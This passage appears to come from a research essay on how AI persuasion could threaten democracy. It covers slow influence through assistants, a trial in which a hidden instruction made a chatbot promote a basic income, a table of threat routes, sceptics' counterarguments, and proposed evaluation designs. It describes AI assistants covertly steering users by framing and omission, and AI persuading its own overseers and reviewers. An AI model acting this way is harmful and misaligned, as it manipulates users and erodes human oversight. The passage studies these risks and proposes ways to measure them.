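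Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each has a 20% chance of accepting a bad argument, the chance that three independent reviewers all accept it is 0.8%. If the reviewers tend to be fooled by the same arguments, the chance could be close to 20%. Opinion experiments probably underestimate this threat because they measure average effects across thousands of people, when changing one decision may be enough. But real decision-makers have advisers, rivals and time to reconsider, and no experiment has included all of these.

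### Slow influence through assistants

More than a billion people use AI assistants. Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) argues that these systems are becoming gatekeepers that select, summarise and frame information, often obscuring its source. An assistant could influence people by leaving things out, without making an argument. The assumption behind this threat is that small effects build up over years.

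The longest direct test lasted eight weeks and found an effect on opinion of 0.034 standard deviations. If every eight weeks added the same amount, the effect after four years would be about 0.88 standard deviations, more than twice that of one openly persuasive conversation. It would still be 0.034 if the effect didn't accumulate. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of accumulation in their weekly surveys, but eight weeks is too short to show what would happen over four years.

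Their trial also suggests that an assistant can promote some positions more easily than others. Arguments for a basic income were easier to fit in naturally, so they came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per person, compared with 1.8 for arguments against it. The hidden instruction also seemed to work better when the chatbot was steering people towards a basic income.

The studies of Fox News and Twitter make a long-run effect on voting plausible, but users of those channels could see and criticise the content together. An AI assistant gives each user a different answer, which makes a bias harder to notice. The biases of competing assistants might also cancel out. The studies could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a biased assistant, and short experiments cannot show which.

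The table shows how far opinion experiments are likely to mislead about each threat.

| Route to harm | Main assumption | Nearest evidence | Likely error from relying on opinion experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing minds in a major election | Many people have the conversation and later switch votes | Campaign trials; hidden persuasion trial | Overestimate |
| Mobilising supporters | People who agree will act if prompted | Petition experiments; voting reminders | Underestimate |
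| Faking a crowd | People or officials follow apparent majorities | Fake votes on comments; Hong Kong protests | Unclear; warnings probably exaggerate the effect on protest |
| Rare violence | A few people near the threshold are enough | Studies of platforms and radio | Underestimate if a small average seems safe; size unknown |
| Fraud and recruitment | A few people comply during long contact | Small scam experiments; reported losses | Underestimate |
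| Powerful people and overseers | One persuaded person can change a decision | Brazilian mayors; reviewers of AI answers | Probably underestimate |
| Slow influence through assistants | Small effects accumulate | Eight-week trial; long-run media studies | Unknown |

### Worried and sceptical researchers

In *The impact of advanced AI systems on democracy* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues discuss AI's benefits, but also see a serious possibility that it could weaken citizens' ability to make informed choices, the working of elections, and the principles that democracy rests on. Schroeder and colleagues are more alarmed. They argue that coordinated AI accounts could be much harder to detect than older networks of copied posts, and that societies should build defences before the damage is visible.

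Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reach a different conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that more or better propaganda changes little when people have limited attention and mostly ignore it. Voters also have party loyalties, personal experience and other sources of information. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024, although many commentators had predicted that AI would disrupt that year's elections. In September 2026, after the large persuasion experiments, Simon called AI "a worryingly-good persuader" in the title of an essay, but he still advised readers not to panic.

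The best reply to the sceptics is that their evidence comes mostly from older systems and from the outcomes that are hardest to change. The 2024 figure counts only misinformation that fact-checkers examined, so it leaves out private conversations, true but selective messages, and any AI content they failed to recognise. Online persuasion could also have an average effect near zero in a presidential race and still cause serious harm through fraud or a few additional attacks. If a new method works, the harm it causes may be the first clear evidence that it does.

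The sceptics can answer that this reasoning would justify alarm about any new medium, whatever the evidence showed. Similar claims about personalised political advertising after 2016 turned out to be exaggerated. Alarm can also do harm, since people who believe fakes are everywhere may stop trusting accurate reports, and politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated. The sceptics can also cite Chen and colleagues, who found their chatbots as persuasive as real campaign advertisements but concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because so few people would talk to them.

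Both sides accept that AI can persuade people in experiments. They disagree mainly about whether reaching people will remain difficult, and about who has to provide the evidence before governments act. The sceptics have the better evidence on mass persuasion in high-profile elections. Their argument that people's attention is limited is much weaker for fraud, where the fraudster needs only a few replies, and hardly applies to an overseer who is paid to read what an AI writes.

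### What a useful evaluation would measure

A useful evaluation would use records to count how often people carry out the act a threat model is about. For mobilisation, that could mean counting completed petition signatures or votes recorded in public files. For fraud, it could mean checking whether participants send part of a real bonus to a partner who has given them good reason to be suspicious, with the researchers refunding the money afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues came close to this, but they measured whether people said they would sign a petition, which is weaker evidence than actual signatures.

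An experiment could compare a persuasive chatbot with three control groups: one that gets a plain request to act, one that reads the same facts on a page, and one that has a conversation about something else. This would separate the effect of being asked from the effects of the facts and the conversation, which the petition experiments could not do.

To measure reach, researchers would offer the conversation to a random sample of people without paying them, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the right estimate to use in a threat model of mass influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point rise in turnout from a base of 50%, researchers would need about 440,000 people in each of two groups, although data on past voting can reduce that number. Only platforms, AI companies and large campaigns contact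 that many people, so independent researchers would need their cooperation.

Evaluators should also record people's views beforehand, ideally weeks earlier so that the question doesn't reveal the study's purpose. They could then report the effect on action separately for supporters, opponents and undecided people. Without that split, a chatbot that mobilises 50 supporters looks the same as one that converts 50 opponents, although the two call for different safeguards. Akbulut and colleagues split their results this way for changes in belief but not for behaviour.

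A single ten-minute conversation followed by an immediate choice does not test the delayed effects that matter for voting or the prolonged contact involved in fraud and AI companionship. In a study of voting, the opportunity to act should come weeks after the conversation, from an organisation with no visible link to the study. In a study of fraud or AI companions, the contact itself should last for weeks.

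Rare outcomes require other methods because even a large trial can miss them. If none of 10,000 participants commits a violent act, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper 95% limit), or 15,000 people in a country of 50 million adults. Evaluators can instead test how a model responds to simulated users who describe a plan to hurt someone, and how those responses change over a long conversation. After release, companies could give independent researchers protected access to chat records, so the researchers can compare people who went on to commit violence or lose money with similar people who did not.
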